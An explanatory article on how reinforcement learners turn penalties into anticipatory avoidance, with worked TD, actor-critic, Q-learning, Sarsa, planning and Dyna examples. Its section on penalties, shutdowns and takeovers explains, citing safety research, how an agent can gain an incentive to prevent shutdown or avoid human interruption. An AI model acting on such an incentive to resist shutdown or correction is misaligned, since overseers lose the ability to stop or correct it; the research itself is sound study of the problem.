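# How reinforcement learning turns repeated correction after the event into avoidance beforehand

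## Correcting after the event and avoiding beforehand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. These rewards change what the program does later, without anyone showing it the right action. If an obstacle or a person keeps stopping the program at the same place, it may start to turn away well before it gets there.

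Two delivery robots work in the same building, where a corridor on their route ends at a barrier. The first robot drives up to the barrier, stops against it, backs off and steers round, and the next day it does the same. The second robot began that way too, but after running into the barrier several hundred times and losing reward each time, it now turns off at a junction twenty metres earlier, where nothing blocks its way. Its program may contain only a table in which "left" has a higher number than "straight on" for this junction, with no map and no calculation about what lies ahead, although an onlooker would probably say that the robot foresees the barrier.

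### Feedback and feedforward control

Control engineers distinguish two ways of keeping a quantity at its target. Feedback control measures an error after it has arisen and acts on it. A room thermostat, for example, compares the temperature of the room with a set point, say 20 °C, and turns the heating up when the room is colder. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) writes the error as e = r − y, the target minus the measurement. The simplest controller makes its output proportional to that error, u = K·e, where the gain K sets how strongly it reacts.

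Feedforward control measures a cause or cue of an error and acts on it before the error arises. With an outdoor sensor added, a thermostat can turn up the heating as soon as the weather turns cold, while the room is still at 20 °C. The textbook *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* describes a house heated by feedforward alone, with no indoor thermostat. An outdoor sensor drives the fuel valve, and a fixed schedule sets the valve anywhere from fully shut to fully open according to the outdoor temperature. Many boilers use a similar schedule, typically raising the water temperature from 60 °C when it is 18 °C outside to 82 °C when it is −18 °C, or about 0.6 degrees for each degree that the weather cools. Whoever drew up the schedule worked out beforehand how cold weather affects a house, so the boiler can follow it without making a forecast.

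A feedback controller can reduce the effect of a disturbance without information about its cause. Suppose a cold spell would cool a room by 4 degrees if the heating did not respond, and a feedback controller adds 4 degrees of warmth for every degree of error. The room settles where the error equals the cooling minus the added warmth, e = 4 − 4e, which gives an error of 0.8 degrees. An open window that let out the same heat would leave the same error. *Physical AI* rates feedback as most valuable where the model of the system is incomplete. For example, a robot arm that picks up an object of unknown weight can correct for the weight once the sensors register that the arm has moved differently than expected.

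Feedback can act only after a deviation has appeared, which is why Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, calls it imperfect by definition. A controller that also adds up past errors can eventually remove the last 0.8 degrees, but it cannot undo the dip that triggered the correction. The designer also cannot raise the gain without limit. If the sensor or the heater responds with a delay, a strong correction arrives when the room has already recovered, pushes the temperature past the target, and can cause growing swings.

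A feedforward controller that adds exactly 4 degrees of warmth as the cold spell takes hold leaves no error, but this depends on its schedule being right. If it adds 3.2 degrees, the room ends up 0.8 degrees too cold. If it adds 8, the room ends up 4 degrees too hot, which is as large an error as doing nothing would leave, and any bigger correction is worse than none. The cue can also be misleading. If an outdoor sensor in direct sun registers a warm day, the schedule cuts the heating, and no part of the system detects that the room has gone cold. Feedforward could be free of error in principle, as Principia Cybernetica Web acknowledges, but not in practice. Robots therefore often combine feedforward with feedback. The main command comes from calculating the torques that a movement needs, and feedback corrects the remaining errors caused by friction, contact and wrong parameters.

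The first robot in the corridor corrects by feedback. The second turns at a cue, much as the boiler responds to the outdoor thermometer, but it learned its schedule from collisions instead of getting it from an engineer.

### States, rewards, values and policies

The learning program is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. The two interact in steps. At step t the environment is in a state, Sₜ, which represents the information the agent can use to choose what to do, such as the robot's position and battery level. The basic theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The agent picks an action, Aₜ, such as "left" or "straight on". One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and the environment is in a new state, Sₜ₊₁.

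The agent's objective is the sum of the rewards to come, and not just the next one. Discounting gives later rewards less weight by means of a number γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of −10 that arrives on the third step from now is discounted to −8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent could never learn to turn off early to avoid a barrier several steps away.

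A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy may be a lookup table, a neural network or a program that searches through possible futures, so an agent can have a policy whether or not it plans.

The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, under a given policy:

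vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Reward and value come apart at the junction. Suppose the barrier costs 10 points, three steps after the robot leaves the junction straight ahead, and no other rewards exist. A robot that goes straight on half the time has a junction value of −4.05, although the junction itself has never cost it anything. For a robot that always turns left the value of the same junction is 0, and the barrier still stands where it stood.

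To choose between turning and going straight, the agent needs the value of each action in a state, qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]. Here "straight on" has a value of −8.1 and "left" has a value of 0, so an agent that picks the action with the higher value turns left. A learner starts without these true values and has to estimate them from experience, using update rules that carry value from later states back to earlier ones.

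A model-free agent learns values or a policy from experience, without an explicit model that predicts what actions lead to. At the junction it compares two stored numbers. A model-based agent uses such a model to compute the consequences of its actions before choosing one. It works out that going straight leads to the corridor and then to the barrier, which carries a penalty of 10. Both agents turn left, so you can't tell from the turn alone which kind of agent made it.

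A single program can combine the two. A noughts-and-crosses player that looks up the value of each position it could move to uses the rules of the game as a model of its own next move, but it has no model of its opponent. After enough games, it can set traps several moves deep for a short-sighted opponent without searching through sequences of future moves.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also describe reward as feedback, but in a different sense from feedback control. The thermostat's error changes what the heating does now, whereas a reward changes the stored numbers, and through them what the agent does the next time it comes to a similar state.

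### Penalties, shutdowns and takeovers

To say that something "stopped" the robot leaves open what happened to its rewards, and a learner's later behaviour depends on that.

A penalty is a negative reward for an unwanted event. A robot that collects empty cans might get 1 for each can and −3 whenever someone has to rescue it with a flat battery. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, where γ is the discount factor, so the states keep their order and the best policy stays the same. Adding 3 to every reward in the example gives the robot 0 for a rescue, 4 for a can and 3 for an uneventful step. None of these rewards is negative, but the robot still has as much to lose from a rescue as before.

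In an interruption, an outside party stops the learner or replaces its action, with or without a penalty. Some interruptions end the stream of reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test tasks for learning agents, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) consider an agent for which shutdown means a return of 0. If that agent could have expected 20 more points, it loses 20 when someone switches it off, even though nobody has applied a penalty. If it could have expected −20, it gains 20. The first agent would do better by preventing the shutdown and the second by causing it. The shutdown is neutral only if the expected future reward is zero. The constant c now matters, because adding a large enough c to every reward before the shutdown makes an agent lose from a shutdown that it would otherwise have gained from.

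In one of their tasks, the agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it has to pass a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the run ends. When held, the agent keeps losing 1 point per step and never reaches the goal.

A temporary shutdown can also change what an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. The outdoor job then brings 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot has an incentive to stay inside. Its operators wanted the opposite because the outdoor job was more important. Orseau and Armstrong argue that the shutdown is part of the task from the robot's perspective, just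 as a wall would be.

They therefore define an interruption that leaves the task alone. An outside party replaces the agent's action for a time and then hands control back, while the same action in the same state still leads to the same results. In state s the agent then follows a mixture of two policies:

INT(π)(a|s) = θ·I(s)·πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and πᴵᴺᵀ is the imposed one, which might make a robot step back from the edge of a cliff. I(s), a number from 0 to 1, measures how much state s warrants an interruption, and θ is the upper limit on the probability that one begins.

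A takeover can still reduce the agent's reward, because the agent ends up somewhere else. In the grid world of *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017), the agent earns 10 points for every step it spends in one particular cell and loses 1 point for every step anywhere else. When a simulated human presses a red button, remote control moves the agent away from its cell in a random direction, and some time later the agent resumes its work. The reward function has no penalty for the takeover itself, but each step away leaves the agent 11 points worse off than a step in its cell would have.

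Whether an agent learns to avoid such takeovers depends on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed several common algorithms and concluded that some ignore the replaced actions completely, while others go to various lengths to avoid replacements that lower their reward. A finding about penalties therefore does not automatically apply to takeovers or shutdowns.

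Two questions remain about the robot that turns off at the junction. The first is how corrections that always come after the event can teach it to avoid the event beforehand, if nothing in the robot represents the barrier at the moment it turns. The second is what kind of control this is, since the trained robot acts on a cue before any error, as a feedforward controller does, but learned that response entirely from past errors.

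## Theory: how a penalty changes the value of earlier states

A penalty arrives only after the unwanted event, but it can lower the values of states that the agent passed through beforehand. A three-state example can be worked out by hand. States S1, S2 and S3 lie in a row, and an agent that starts at S1 can go on or leave at each of them. Going on leads from S1 to S2 and from S2 to S3 without a penalty. Going on from S3 brings a penalty of 10 and ends the run. Leaving at any of the three states brings a penalty of 1 and also ends the run. S3 corresponds to the stretch of corridor right in front of the barrier, and S1 is as far from the penalty of 10 as the robot's junction was from the barrier penalty, although turning off now brings a penalty too.

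### The temporal-difference update

The agent keeps an estimate V of the value of each state and corrects it after every step:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

S is the state the agent was just in, S′ is the state it has reached, and R is the reward it received on the way. The temporal-difference error, δ, is R plus the discounted value of S′, minus the value of S. The learning rate, α, sets how much of this error is added to the estimated value of S. No state follows the end of a run, so the value of S′ is taken as 0 there. In the example, α is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and all values start at 0.

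Suppose the agent always goes on. In run 1 it moves from S1 to S2 and from S2 to S3 without any error, because every reward and every estimate so far is 0. Then it goes on from S3 and loses 10. The error is −10, and the value of S3 drops to −5.

In run 2 the agent again moves from S2 to S3, but this time the error at S2 is 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5. The value of S2 drops to −2.25 before the agent receives any penalty in this run. The error is negative only because run 1 left the value of S3 at −5. In run 3 the lowered value of S2 reduces the value of S1 in the same way.

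| Values after | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| run 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| run 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| run 3 | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
| very many runs | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

The values stop changing when every error is 0. At that point S3 has a value of −10, S2 has 0.9 times that, or −9, and S1 has 0.9 times the value of S2, or −8.1. Each update involves only two neighbouring states, but S1 still ends up with the correct discounted value of a penalty three steps away.

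A learner could also wait until the run ends and then adjust each state's value towards the discounted penalty that followed it. After run 1 this would give −4.05, −4.5 and −5, so the penalty would affect S1 straight away. However, this learner cannot update its values during a run, and it would never learn in a task that doesn't end. The temporal-difference learner waits only one step, but it updates each estimate using another, which is called bootstrapping, and its early estimates are wrong. The estimates still provably converge to the true values if the policy is fixed, the table has one entry per state, the agent keeps visiting the states, and the learning rate shrinks suitably.

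Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that a prediction such as the −9 at S2 is a kind of recollection of what happened before in the same or similar situations. The prediction works because situations recur and because the agent keeps responding to them in the same way while it learns the values. The entry for S2 does not record what the barrier is or how far away it is, so a penalty of 9 on the very next step would give S2 the same value.

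### The critic and the actor

State values do not yet tell the agent what to do. In an actor-critic arrangement, one component, the critic, learns the values, and a second component, the actor, learns which action to take. The actor stores a preference H(s, a) for each action in each state and chooses actions with higher preferences more often, typically with a probability proportional to e raised to the preference. Both components learn from the critic's error:

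H(S, A) ← H(S, A) + βδ

where β is the actor's own learning rate. A negative error makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it has just taken in that state, and a positive error makes it more likely to.

Suppose the actor starts with a preference of 3 for going on and 0 for leaving, so that it leaves about 5% of the time, and that β is 0.1. By chance, it goes on at every state in the first three runs. The error at S2 is −4.5 in both run 2 and run 3, which lowers the preference for going on there to 2.1. The probability of leaving at S2 therefore rises to 11%, although the agent has not yet left at any state.

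If the agent does leave at S2 in the next run, it receives a reward of −1, and the error is −1 − (−4.5) = +3.5. This loss is smaller than the 4.5 the critic predicted for S2, so the actor's preference for leaving increases, and the probability of leaving at S2 rises to 15%. Right after run 1, when the value of S2 was still 0, the same action would have produced an error of −1 and made the agent less likely to leave. After run 3, leaving at S1 would still barely change the actor's preferences, because the error there would be only +0.01.

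Barto calls an objective "tactical" if it counts only the immediate consequence of an action and "strategic" if it also counts later ones. The actor learns tactically, since it uses only the critic's latest number. But that number includes an estimate of all the penalties that follow, so the actor improves the agent's long-term results without computing them.

The same arrangement can reproduce the avoidance seen in animals. In *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) simulated rats that hear a warning tone before a series of electric shocks and can press a lever to end the trial. A shock counts as −4 and a press as −0.2, with a discount factor of 0.9. At first, the simulated rats tend to escape, pressing after the shocks have begun. By the end of twelve training sessions, they mostly press during the tone, before any shock.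 Myers and colleagues point out that actor-critic models share features with two-factor theory, an older psychological account that also divides avoidance learning into two processes.

### A learner whose only signal was failure

A well-known early learner of this kind is the pole-balancing program in Barto, Sutton and Anderson's *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983). The program pushes a cart to balance a pole hinged to it. One of its two elements learns which way to push, and the other is a critic. Both receive a signal only when the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of its track, with no reward for good balancing. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program had already passed evaluations backwards in a similar way, and Donald Michie and Roger Chambers had studied a similar pole-balancing task in the 1960s.

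A failure usually follows a long series of pushes, and the failure alone doesn't show which push caused it. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto describe a learner that divides the possible positions and speeds of a cart and pole into 162 regions and has to find the right push for each. As failures accumulate, the critic also lowers the value of regions "close" to failure, and the learner tries to avoid those too. In a typical run, the pole fell or the cart hit a stop about 70 times before the program managed 10,000 steps (a little over three minutes of simulated time) without a failure.

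In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, Jervis and Fallside (1992) describe balancing as a by-product of avoiding the penalty for a fall. They ran the 1983 controller on a real pendulum, where its performance also improved as it learned.

Selfridge and colleagues then added a penalty, a tenth as large as the one for failure, for every moment the pole was within one degree of vertical. Keeping a pole almost upright is the natural way to balance it, but the learner cut the pole's time in that range from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further, but failures also became more frequent, because hitting the stops was now less bad by comparison. What the learner avoids, and how strongly, therefore depends on the penalties for the alternatives, as it does for the agent at S2.

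They also tested how well the learned responses carried over to new conditions. After training with a light pole, the learner needed only 20 more failures to master a pole ten times as heavy, compared with 86 when it started untrained. It had more trouble with a tilted track, which they approximated by making the push stronger in one direction. A learner trained on one tilt did badly when they reversed it, because its responses suited the conditions it had trained in. It could balance the pole on both tilts without failing only after several switches, with full training each time.

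### How early it pays to leave

A penalty lowers the values of earlier and earlier states, but if the exits are reliable, the best policy is still to leave at S3, the last exit before the penalty. Leaving gives a reward of −1 at every exit, and discounting makes that loss smaller the later it comes. Measured from S1, leaving at S1 is worth −1, leaving at S2 is worth −0.9, and leaving at S3 is worth −0.81. With no discounting (γ = 1), all three exits would be equally good.

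The large negative values in the table are for an agent that always goes on. Once the agent leaves at S3 every time, the value of S3 rises towards −1, S2 towards −0.9 and S1 towards −0.81.

An unreliable exit can make it better to leave earlier. Suppose that an attempt to leave at S3 fails one time in five, and the agent then receives −10 instead of −1. Leaving at S3 is now worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−10) = −2.8. From S2, going on is worth 0.9 × (−2.8) = −2.52 at best, whereas leaving is worth −1, so the agent should leave at S2. It should still not leave at S1, because going on to the reliable exit at S2 is worth −0.9. A failure rate above about 1.2% at S3 is enough to make S2 the better place to leave. If the exit at S2 also fails more often than that, the agent should leave at S1.

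Discounting also limits how far in advance an agent will avoid a penalty. In a much longer row of states with a single exit far before the barrier, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10 counts as about 1.09 from 21 steps before S3 and about 0.98 from 22 steps before it. Leaving carries a penalty of 1, so an agent will leave if the exit is 21 steps before S3. If the exit is 22 steps before S3, the agent will go past it and receive the penalty of 10, even if all its estimates are exact.

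A learner may also leave earlier than the best policy would. Suppose that the exits are reliable but the actor-critic agent settles on leaving at S2 after three runs of always going on. The value of S2 moves towards −1, while the value of S3 stays at −8.75 because the agent no longer goes there. That estimate was fair for an agent that goes on at S3, but it is far too low for one that would leave there. If the agent later goes on from S2, the error is 0.9 × (−8.75) − (−1), or about −6.9, which makes it even less likely to go on again, although S3 has a reliable exit. To correct the estimate, the agent would have to reach S3 and leave there, probably several times.

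### Q-learning and Sarsa

Instead of learning state values and preferences separately, an agent can learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and normally take the action with the highest value. Two widely used updates differ only in what they take from the next state. In Q-learning it is the highest stored action value:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

In Sarsa it is the value of the action A′ that the agent actually takes next:

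Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

The name lists the five items in the update: state, action, reward, state, action.

Sarsa is an on-policy method, which means it learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including that policy's mistakes and experiments. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns the values of one policy while the agent follows another. The policy it learns about always takes the best action. An off-policy method can learn from the behaviour of an older controller or a person, as long as that behaviour sometimes includes each action the learned policy would take.

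The difference affects where the agent leaves. Agents in training need to try actions that do not look best, and they often do this by picking an action at random in, say, 10% of steps. At S3 half of these random choices are to go on, so an agent that has learned to leave at S3 still takes the penalty on 5% of its visits. Sarsa includes these penalties in its estimates, so it values arriving at S3 at 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45 and going on from S2 at −1.31. Leaving at S2 gives a reward of −1, so the Sarsa agent leaves there. Q-learning values S3 as if the agent would always leave there, which makes going on from S2 worth −0.9, so its agent goes on. As long as both keep exploring, the Sarsa agent does better, with an average return from S2 of about −1.02 compared with −1.29 for the Q-learning agent.

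In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall. When the agent chooses its moves at random 10% of the time, Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge and collects more reward during training.

If the agents gradually explore less, both methods eventually learn the same path along the cliff. In the three-state task, Sarsa switches back to leaving at S3 once random choices make up less than about 2.5% of steps. Two agents with the same penalties and surroundings can keep different distances from a danger because only one method accounts for the agent's own random choices.

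Both methods provably converge when the values are stored in a table. Q-learning converges to the optimal action values, whatever policy produces the experience, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. For Sarsa to converge to them, exploration must also fall toward zero over time.

### What speeds up or blocks the spread

With the simple temporal-difference update, the effect of a new penalty moves back by one state per run. The value of S1 first changes in run 3, and the value of a state 100 steps before S3 could not change until run 101.

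Eligibility traces shorten this. The learner keeps a trace e(s) for each state, which goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by a factor γλ at every step, with λ between 0 and 1. Each error now changes all the states in proportion to their traces:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

With λ = 0.8, the traces shrink by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the penalty arrives in run 1, the traces of S1, S2 and S3 are 0.52, 0.72 and 1, and the three values drop at once to −2.59, −3.6 and −5. Leaving at S1 in run 2 would already produce an error of +1.59. With λ = 0, the update reduces to the simple one. With λ = 1, the values after run 1 are −4.05, −4.5 and −5, the same as for the learner that waits until the end of the run. The drawback is that traces spread the penalty to every recent state, including one that the agent happened to pass through before an accident. The agent needs further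 experience to average out such coincidences.

With replay, the agent stores its past steps and applies the update to them again later. If it replays run 1 in reverse order, starting from S3, the values of S1, S2 and S3 become −1.52, −3.38 and −7.5 without a second collision. Enough repetitions would bring them to −8.1, −9 and −10, so a single real penalty can be enough to fill in the whole table. At S2 the agent still only looks up a stored number, because it did the extra computation earlier.

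Untried actions can stop Q-learning from spreading a penalty to earlier states. If the agent has gone on from S3 three times but never left, going on has a value of −8.75 there, while leaving still has its initial value of 0. Q-learning uses the higher of the two to update the value of going on from S2, which therefore stays at 0 no matter how often the penalty follows. Sarsa would use −8.75 if the agent went on from S3 again.

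The 0 does little harm in this example. An agent that picks the action with the highest value will soon try leaving at S3 and receive a penalty of 1, which then spreads to S2. The penalty of 10 does not need to spread further back, because the agent can avoid it at S3. But if S3 offered a hundred actions and all of them led to the penalty of 10, the agent would have to try every one before Q-learning lowered the value of going on from S2 at all. A blocked exit also keeps that value from falling until the agent tries it.

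In an actor-critic learner, the critic can learn that a state leads to a penalty even if the learner has never tried the action that avoids it, but the actor cannot learn to prefer an action it never takes. In the model by Myers and colleagues, each simulated rat has 100 possible actions, and only one is pressing the lever. It can choose six times during a 60-second warning before the first shock, but only once during a 10-second warning. If it chose at random, it would press at least once during about 6% of the long warnings and 1% of the short ones. The simulated rats learned much less avoidance with the short warning. Real rats of the same strain also did poorly with a 10-second warning, which some researchers attribute to fear making them freeze. The simulation contains no fear, so having fewer chances to press the lever could explain at least part of the real rats' poor performance.

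States that look alike to the learner share a value, which can help or do harm. Barto requires the critic's input to distinguish situations with different futures. Suppose that S3 looks exactly like a harmless place where going on brings no penalty, and that the agent reaches both equally often. Going on then has an average value of −5 and leaving has a value of −1, so the agent leaves both places, although it has no need to leave the harmless one. If the harmless place is more than nine times as common as S3, going on has an average value above −1. The agent then goes on at both and takes the full penalty every time it is at S3, and further training will not change this. It could tell the two places apart if its input included the previous state.

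Shared values let the learner apply one experience to many situations. For the critic of the simulated rats, the warning tone is a single input that stays on during the shocks. A shock therefore lowers the value of the whole warning period directly, without working back step by step, but the critic cannot distinguish the first second of the tone from the last. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, in a less orderly way than in the critic, and new training can overwrite what the network had learned about a danger.

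## Theory: what explicit planning does differently on the same task

Q-learning, Sarsa and actor-critic agents must receive a penalty at least once before they can learn to avoid it. A planning agent can avoid a penalty it has never received if its model of the environment includes the penalty.

A planner, like the model-based agent at the junction, works out what its actions lead to before it chooses one. In the three-state task, its model gives the next state and the reward for every state and action, so it can work backwards from the end. Leaving at S3 is worth −1, so going on is worth −0.9 at S2 and −0.81 at S1, which is better than leaving at either state for −1. The planner therefore goes on twice and leaves at S3. If its model comes from a floor plan that shows the barrier, it can do this on its first run.

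The general form of this calculation is

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′)]

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A Q-learner that has tried every action often enough stores the same numbers, so both agents behave identically until something in the task changes.

### Blocking two exits

Suppose someone blocks the exits at S2 and S3, so that trying to use either one now brings a penalty of 10 instead of 1 and ends the run. The exit at S1 still works, so the agent should now use that one. The trained Q-learner keeps its learning rate of 0.5 and always takes the action with the higher value.

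| Values after | Going on from S1 | Going on from S2 | Leaving at S2 | Leaving at S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| run 1 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 | −5.5 |
| run 2 | −0.81 | −2.93 | −1 | −7.75 |
| run 3 | −0.86 | −2.93 | −5.5 | −7.75 |
| run 4 | −1.74 | −4.95 | −5.5 | −8.88 |

Leaving at S1 stays at −1 throughout, and going on from S3 stays at −10.

In run 1 the agent goes on twice without any error, tries to leave at S3 and loses 10. The value of leaving there drops to −1 + 0.5 × (−10 + 1) = −5.5.

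In run 2, the step from S2 to S3 has a target of 0.9 × (−5.5) = −4.95, so the value of going on from S2 falls from −0.9 to −2.93. By then the agent is already at S3, where leaving still looks better than going on, so it leaves and loses 10 again.

In run 3 the agent prefers the exit at S2, which has a stored value of −1, and receives its third penalty. The value of going on from S1 has barely changed, because the exit at S2 was still valued at −1 when the agent arrived there.

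In run 4 the best stored value at S2 is −2.93, so the value of going on from S1 falls to −1.74. But the agent has already moved past S1. It goes on from S2, since −2.93 is better than −5.5, and takes a fourth penalty at S3. In run 5 it leaves at S1, because −1 is better than −1.74.

A planner that starts with the old model and has to discover the blocked exits itself takes two penalties. In run 1 it tries to leave at S3, loses 10 and corrects that entry in its model. When it recalculates before run 2, S3 is worth −10, so going on from S2 is worth −9, but leaving at S2 still appears to cost 1. Going on from S1 is therefore worth −0.9, so the planner goes to S2, tries to leave and loses 10. Before run 3 it calculates that S2 is worth −9 at best and going on from S1 is worth −8.1, so it leaves at S1.

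The Q-learner lowers the value of going on only after it has gone on, so it repeats the mistake once at S2 and once at S1. The planner applies what happened at S3 to its choices at S2 and S1 before it sets off again. The learning rate does not explain the difference in penalties, since the Q-learner still takes four with a learning rate of 1, and a planner that moves its predicted rewards only halfway towards what it receives still takes two.

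If someone tells the planner about both blocked exits, it takes no penalties, since it can calculate the −8.1 straight away. Giving a Q-learner the same information is harder. An engineer could write −10 into its two entries for leaving at S2 and S3, but the entries for going on would still be −0.9 and −0.81, so the agent would take two more penalties before it left at S1.

### The revaluation test

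A revaluation test changes an outcome, or the route to it, and then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour before experiencing the new consequence of that behaviour. In the three-state task, an experimenter could place the agent at S2 and S3, make it leave from each until it has learned the new penalty, and then return it to S1. The planner leaves at S1 on its first choice, while the Q-learner goes on because it has never travelled from S1 to a blocked exit.

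Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe how psychologists apply the same logic to animals. An animal learns to press two levers for pellets of two different flavours. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness away from the levers, and afterwards lets the animal press either lever without delivering pellets. An animal that relies on the outcome it expects should prefer the lever for the other flavour, whereas one that relies on how rewarding each lever has been should treat them alike. Withholding the pellets prevents new learning during the test, and using two levers controls for a general loss of appetite. Rats and people pass such tests under some conditions and fail under others.

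In a well-designed test, explicit planning and model-free learning differ in whether they can pass at all, rather than how quickly they learn. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated several algorithms in small mazes and found no parameter settings that let a failing algorithm pass. A model-free learner generally has to travel from the test state to the changed place before its values at the test state can change.

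An agent that fails the test may still have a model. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. They then cut the larger reward to 1 and let the agents train only in a small zone around that end point. No agent could leave the zone without ending the run. To pass, an agent had to start heading for the other end point from everywhere else in the grid.

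Of three simple agents that learned a model, only one passed. It predicted one step at a time and updated the values of states chosen at random from the whole grid. The second agent was identical except that it updated only the state it was in, so what it learned about the change never spread to states outside the zone. The third predicted two steps at a time, and its predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as it had before the change. Both failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free Sarsa agent also failed but earned more, because it kept collecting the remaining 1 point.

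Larger systems had similar trouble. Wan and colleagues report that PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models from images, adapted poorly to this kind of change. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had already reported a similar result from an earlier version of the test on MuZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model.

### Passing without a model

An agent can also pass a revaluation test without planning if its observations or memory distinguish the changed situation. Suppose a lamp, visible throughout the corridor, lights up whenever the exits at S2 and S3 are blocked. If the Q-learner trained with the lamp both on and off, it has separate entries for the two cases. With the lamp on, continuing from S1 has a value of −8.1 and leaving has a value of −1, so the agent leaves as soon as someone blocks the exits. An observer who had not noticed the lamp might conclude that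 the agent plans.

Akam and colleagues found this problem in the two-step task, which researchers often use to detect planning in people. On each trial, the subject chooses between two actions. Each action usually leads to its own place but sometimes leads to the other action's place, and the chance of a reward at each place changes over time. A planner that gets a reward after a rare transition should switch actions, because the other action usually leads to the place that gave the reward. A simple model-free learner instead repeats the action it took before the reward.

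In simulations, a model-free agent that treated the place and outcome of the last trial as part of its current state learned fixed rules, such as "after a reward in place *a*, choose action A". The usual analysis, which compares each trial with the next, would have made it look like a planner. An analysis reaching several trials back showed that it was not planning, because only the latest trial affected its choice. A more elaborate agent estimated which place was currently better and applied a fixed rule to that estimate. Its behaviour looked very similar to a planner's over many trials, and in a simplified version of the task it earned about as much reward as a planner. The researchers could tell the two apart by fitting models to 10 sessions of 10,000 trials each, but a person typically completes only about 200 trials.

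Planning also has little benefit on the original task. The planner received a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise reports that planning does not improve accuracy on this task. In the simplified version, which had more predictable transitions and larger differences in reward, the planner received a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the model-free agent. But this version also made the fixed rules more useful.

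One remedy is to occasionally reverse which action usually leads to which place, as the experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* does. A rule such as "after a reward in place *a*, choose action A" then stops working at each reversal, while a planner only needs to update its transition probabilities. Akam and colleagues note that an agent could still handle reversals with fixed rules, but it would have to track more complicated hidden states.

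Memory can make it hard to classify a system as model-free or model-based. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They gave it a record of another agent's wandering through an unfamiliar grid. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy, and often went through places missing from the record. The network's weights did not change during the test, and Fang and Rajan concluded from its internal workings that it used neither standard model-free nor standard model-based methods. But they had trained it to imitate optimal actions in many other grids, so the result doesn't show that learning from penalties alone would produce the same ability.

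A revaluation test is therefore most informative when it introduces a kind of change the agent has never trained on. Even then, passing the test shows that the agent combined separate experiences, but not how or when it did so.

### Dyna: planning between runs

In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, the agent learns values from real steps, as a Q-learner does, and also learns a model of what each action leads to. Between real steps, it draws imagined steps from the model and uses them to update the values in the same way. When it acts, it only looks up the stored values.

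With enough imagined steps between runs, a Dyna agent takes two penalties after the exits at S2 and S3 close, the same number as the planner. Two well-chosen steps are enough. After run 1, an imagined step from S2 to S3 lowers the value of continuing at S2 to −2.93, so the agent tries the exit at S2 in run 2 instead of continuing to S3 again. After run 2, an imagined step from S1 to S2 lowers the value of continuing at S1 to −1.74, so the agent leaves at S1 in run 3. If it has no time for imagined steps, it takes four penalties, like any other Q-learner.

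Given enough time, Dyna can handle new rewards and new routes anywhere in the environment without travelling there again. Russek and colleagues found that it passed all three of their maze tests with enough updates and none without them. Choosing steps at random can require many updates, and they gave one related agent 10,000 of them between learning about a new reward and being tested. If an agent replays stored experiences instead of using a model, old memories of leaving at S3 for a penalty of 1 also raise the value again. Russek and colleagues had their replaying agent favour recent experiences.

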